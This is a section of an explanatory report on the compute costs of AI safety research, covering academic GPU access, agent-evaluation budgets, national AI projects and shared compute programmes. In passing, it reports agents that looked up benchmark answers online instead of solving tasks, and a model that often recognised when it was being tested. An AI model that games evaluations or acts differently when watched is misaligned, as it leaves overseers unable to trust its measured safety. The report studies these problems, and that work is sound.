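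Since then, researchers' computing power has grown more through better chips than through more chips. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, recorded the largest set of GPUs in each of thousands of papers from three leading conferences on language AI. Of the 2025 papers that gave the number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median hardware that year had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion calculations a second, about the same as four A100s. This was nearly 14 times the 2020 median, or 1.7-fold growth a year. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, or growing about 5.3-fold a year. Stanford HAI estimates 3.3-fold growth. On either figure, the typical researcher has probably fallen further behind.

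These figures are incomplete, because fewer than two-fifths of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. Papers can also understate what a project needed. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, and 46% of the authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments left out of the paper.

Good research does not always need many GPUs. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported GPU power but received only 27–32% of the citations. Chen and colleagues estimate that ten times as much GPU power moves a paper up by only about 3.5 places in a ranking of 100 similar papers. This is weaker evidence about safety research than about AI research in general, because a paper can be widely cited without helping anyone find out whether a frontier model is dangerous.

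Access also varies between institutions. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions in 2024, or about one for every three users. A group that wants eight for a month takes the share of more than 20 users. In the United States, Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the time on shared national computers between 2014 and 2023. They still rely on the 2024 survey for the number of GPUs that an academic can use, so nobody seems to have repeated it on a larger scale.

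Independent safety researchers are harder to count. Many have no university cluster and must rent chips, win a grant or work with someone who has hardware.

### Which safety research needs a large model

A lot of useful safety research needs only a small model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tested their filters for biology data on models with 6.9 billion weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, training the Pythia model of that size would cost about $12,000. The attacks on the filtered models took 17 hours on two such GPUs, which would cost about $70.

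Researchers can also study a frontier-size open model for a short time. At Spheron's price, renting a server that can hold Kimi K3 costs about $9,000 a week. A week is enough time to run the model on a few thousand prompts and record its internal activity. A well-funded lab could afford that for one experiment, but few could afford to rent the server all year.

| Research | Model it needs | Can a typical university group do it? |
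|---|---|---|
| Checking whether models share mistakes | The models in question, through a hosted service | Yes |
| Developing ways to filter training data or remove knowledge | A few billion weights | Yes, slowly |
| Developing methods for reading a model's internal activity | A small open model at first | Yes |
| Confirming that those methods work at full size | A frontier-size open model | Only with extra money |
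| Studying why a model behaves differently in a test | A model capable enough to recognise the test | Sometimes, with a strong open model |
| Measuring a frontier model's dangerous abilities | That model, ideally without its safeguards | Only with the developer's help if it is closed |

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Nobody knows, for instance, whether Roland and colleagues' method for removing knowledge would work as well in a model the size of Kimi K3. Small models also lack some behaviours. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 often recognised when it was being tested, and researchers cannot study that in a model too weak to notice. For closed models, researchers also need the developer's permission to see the internals, however many GPUs they have.

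### The bill for testing agents

Testing an AI agent costs more than asking a chatbot questions, because an agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task and send a request to the model at each step. The best-documented example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of agents that tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

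The figures behind that average differ hugely. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for each token it read. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on the same web-browsing tasks. One cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, and the other cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. An auditor on a small budget can therefore save a lot by choosing the scaffold well, though a poor choice may make a model look less capable than it is.

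The leaderboard has grown since 2025. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total cost of 242 runs on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $46,000. The median cost of testing one agent on all eight is about $800, which many university groups could pay.

Part of the value came from reading the agents' records, where Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the problem and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They used AI to search the records, but people still had to decide what to look for and check its output. The search also revealed that a fault in one scaffold had leaked answers to the agent, so they had to throw away results they had already paid for.

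Testing agents on short business tasks is much cheaper. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has agents do 40 tasks in construction finance, such as deciding whether to hold back a payment, and repeats each one five times. The whole test costs between $0.78 and $2.98 with an open-weight model, and would cost about $12 to $57 at Claude's prices. A hospital comparing agents for booking appointments could probably afford to repeat its test whenever a new model comes out.

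### How repetition and longer tasks raise the bill

The cost of testing agents is roughly

cost = models × tasks × attempts at each task × price of an attempt.

At the leaderboard's average price per attempt, a health regulator testing five models on 200 tasks would pay $1,840 if each model tried each task once, and $14,720 if each tried it eight times. The other prices in the table come from *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026.

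| Price of an attempt | One attempt per task | Eight attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| $1.84, the leaderboard's average | $1,840 | $14,720 |
| $16.50, GPT-5.5 on a long task | $16,500 | $132,000 |
| $89.90, Claude Opus 4.7 on a long task | $89,900 | $719,200 |

Using cheaper models can reduce this bill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $4.30 a task in the same study, with somewhat worse results. But a regulator that needs to know how safe Opus is has to pay to run Opus itself.

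Repeated attempts matter because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, so a single run can make it look much more dependable than it is. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which an agent succeeded in 60% of single attempts but did only 25% of the tasks correctly eight times in a row.

Rare failures take even more attempts to find. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing something dangerous on each attempt, there is a 37% chance that it won't happen in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 attempts without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000. At $16.50 an attempt, those tests would cost about $5,000 and $50,000 for a single model. The results apply to real use only if the attempts resemble it, which is hard to ensure.

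Hugging Face calculates that running each of the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Nobody has spent that much, and not every test needs eight runs. But the leaderboard's team did stop adding new models so that it could work on reliability.

Some tests are far more expensive because the agent has to train other models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR study in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Careful checking showed that the apparent improvements by two agents were random noise, so a cheaper test without those checks could have given the wrong answer.

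METR's better-known test, which measures the length of tasks that agents can do, needs many more runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff run each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. The runs should take about a day, but fixing faults and checking for cheating extend the work to at least one or two weeks. METR warns that it has limited capacity and may skip some models.

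The method also works less well for the best models, because METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Adding longer tasks costs money, because METR usually pays people to do each task before any model tries it. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its speed-up study, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000.

Auditors can reduce some of these costs:

- They can use fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the compute for some question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the saving is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.
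- They can stop an attempt early. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains a small program to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed. This suits tests of ability better than tests of safety, since an agent might do the most dangerous thing at the end.
- They can share results. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same test because none of them publishes the full records. Hugging Face recommends a common format so that others can reuse them.

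Even with these savings, thorough testing is expensive. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates that evaluating new capabilities properly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. Most university groups can't afford that, but a government institute can. For a frontier developer the expense would be trivial, since five million dollars is 0.01% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But if developers pay the auditors directly, the auditors have a reason to please them. A regulator could avoid this by charging every developer a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

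### What governments can run and build

Governments can afford much more compute than universities, but the cost depends on whether they want to run a model or train one. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for a country without its own frontier developer.

| What the government wants | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| To run open-weight or licensed models on machines it controls | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
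| To adapt an open-weight model to national languages or special fields | Less than $10 million per model |
| To test models and train specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| To train models at the frontier | Billions of dollars, rising every year |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, but the first looks reasonable. A cluster of 64 accelerators, the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, costs about $2.7 million to $3.8 million a year to rent. For $100 million, a government could rent at least 26 such clusters for a year, or fewer if it also paid for staff and secure buildings.

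A model under national control would protect a health service from an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep their own copies of open weights, and the machines to run them, because the United States might also restrict Chinese open models. They think an older model would be good enough for much routine defence, such as reviewing code and deciding which security fixes to install first. It might not be good enough against attackers who have a better model.

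The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects to build up national AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one project in January 2023. But 40% of the countries have only one project, and not all of the projects are finished.

Most of these projects still depend on foreign companies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 63% of the infrastructure and model projects name at least one foreign partner, down from 69% in April. About four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The true shares could be higher, because some governments may not disclose their partners.

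CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud providers only moves its dependence to another part of the American supply chain. That is true, but the new dependence is less dangerous in an emergency, because the chips already installed would probably keep working.

Government investment is also concentrated in a few countries. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed total, and two of them, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, account for nearly two-thirds. The total includes money that has been announced but not yet spent, so governments may have much less compute today than it suggests.

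### Europe's gigafactories and Korea's model

The European Union wants its own large computing sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Woodward and Rogoyski describe plans for four or five, each with about 100,000 accelerators. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest now operating, has about 550,000. When the EU invited bids on 30 July 2026, it raised the number of sites to as many as seven. Together, the sites could have more accelerators than Colossus 2, but they would be in different places and many organisations would share them.

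The EU has yet to find most of the money for its seven planned AI gigafactories. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the public funding at €10 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that this includes contributions from member states, and that the EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips will be American.

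Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) would probably pay for all seven, while the €1 billion would pay for less than half of one.

South Korea's government has supported a large model built with less compute. A group led by SK Telecom trained the model, A.X K1, from scratch and published its weights. According to CNAS's index, it has 519 billion weights, uses 33 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The group used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs for about 73 days.

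That comes to between 1.8 million and 2.7 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the final run would have cost roughly $4 million to $5 million. H200s usually cost more than $2 an hour, and the total leaves out staff, data and earlier experiments, but many governments could afford a project like this. By the usual formula, the run took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

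About 40% of the model projects in the index now train from scratch instead of adapting a foreign model. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. A government may still prefer one because it knows what went into the training data, or because the model handles the national language better.

### Where else the compute could come from

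Public programmes, developers and volunteers all offer compute to people who cannot buy enough of it. They help with different work.

| Source | Running models | Building models | Auditing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's NAIRR | Yes | Small ones | Open models, and some closed ones through partners |
| EuroHPC, British and regional computers | Yes | Yes, below the frontier | Mainly open models |
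| Apertus | Yes, for users with hardware or a host | Yes, because others can reuse the data and code | Only Apertus itself, but in great depth |
| Developers' research credits | Closed models, in small amounts | No | Closed models, from the outside |
| Training pooled over the internet | No | Yes, mostly small models | No |

Free GPUs do not help much with auditing a closed model. An auditor who tests Claude pays Anthropic or a cloud company for each token, and a place on a public supercomputer would not reduce that cost. The auditor could use the supercomputer to test Kimi, or to run the extra models that read the records.

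**The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)** gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the programme and had help from more than 25 companies and nonprofits.

In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, according to Bruch (2026) of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will lead it. But GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the award is for managing the programme and cannot pay for new computers. Even if it could, $7 million a year would rent only about two clusters of 64 accelerators. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when the foundation invited bids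 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*. The programme has helped many small projects, but it would need much more money to give many researchers regular use of a model like K3.

**European, British and regional programmes** have more of their own hardware. Through EuroHPC, the EU and European governments jointly pay for supercomputers and share the time on them. Some of its AI sites are still only planned, such as a $97 million one in Spain for health research. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 1% of the number in Colossus 2. It could run dozens of copies of K3 or train a mid-sized model if other researchers gave up their time on it.

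CNAS counts six new compute projects by states, provinces and cities, such as Bavaria and Tamil Nadu, in the first half of 2026. That is as many as in the previous three years. The University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a shared computer that it expects to serve 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. The computer would let African researchers adapt and study small models without renting from a foreign cloud.

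**Apertus** is a fully open model that a Swiss public consortium trained from scratch. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A government office can therefore get good results from a model well below the frontier for a specific task.

Apertus also shows that compute alone is not enough to catch up. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, yet Kimi is a much stronger model. Moonshot used a more efficient design and put more work into the later stages of training. The Swiss team also limited itself to data it could use openly, which made its task harder. But outsiders can search that data for the source of a fault, which they cannot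 do with Kimi or Claude.

**Research credits** let people use a developer's hosted models without paying. OpenAI, for example, pledged up to $1 million in credits to the NAIRR pilot for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. That would pay for about 25 tests the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or three if auditors repeated every task eight times. Credits are useful for black-box tests and cost the developer little, but they do not let anyone see the weights. The developer may also decide who gets credits and when they end.

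**Pooled training** uses computers in different places to train one model. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Suppose several universities train a model with 10 billion weights, and each update is 20 GB. Sending an update over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 160 seconds. If the computation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle 94% of the time.

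The universities can avoid most of this by letting each site train alone for 100 steps before it exchanges updates. The chips would then wait only about 14% of the time. The company Prime Intellect used this kind of method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers on three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 10²² calculations, or 1% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

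This method splits the calculations between sites, but each site usually still needs enough memory for the whole model. By the rule of 16 bytes per weight, a model with 10 billion weights needs 160 GB during training, which fits on four A100s with 80 GB each. Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB at every site. So a typical university group could join a project to train a model the size of INTELLECT-1, but not one the size of Kimi K3.
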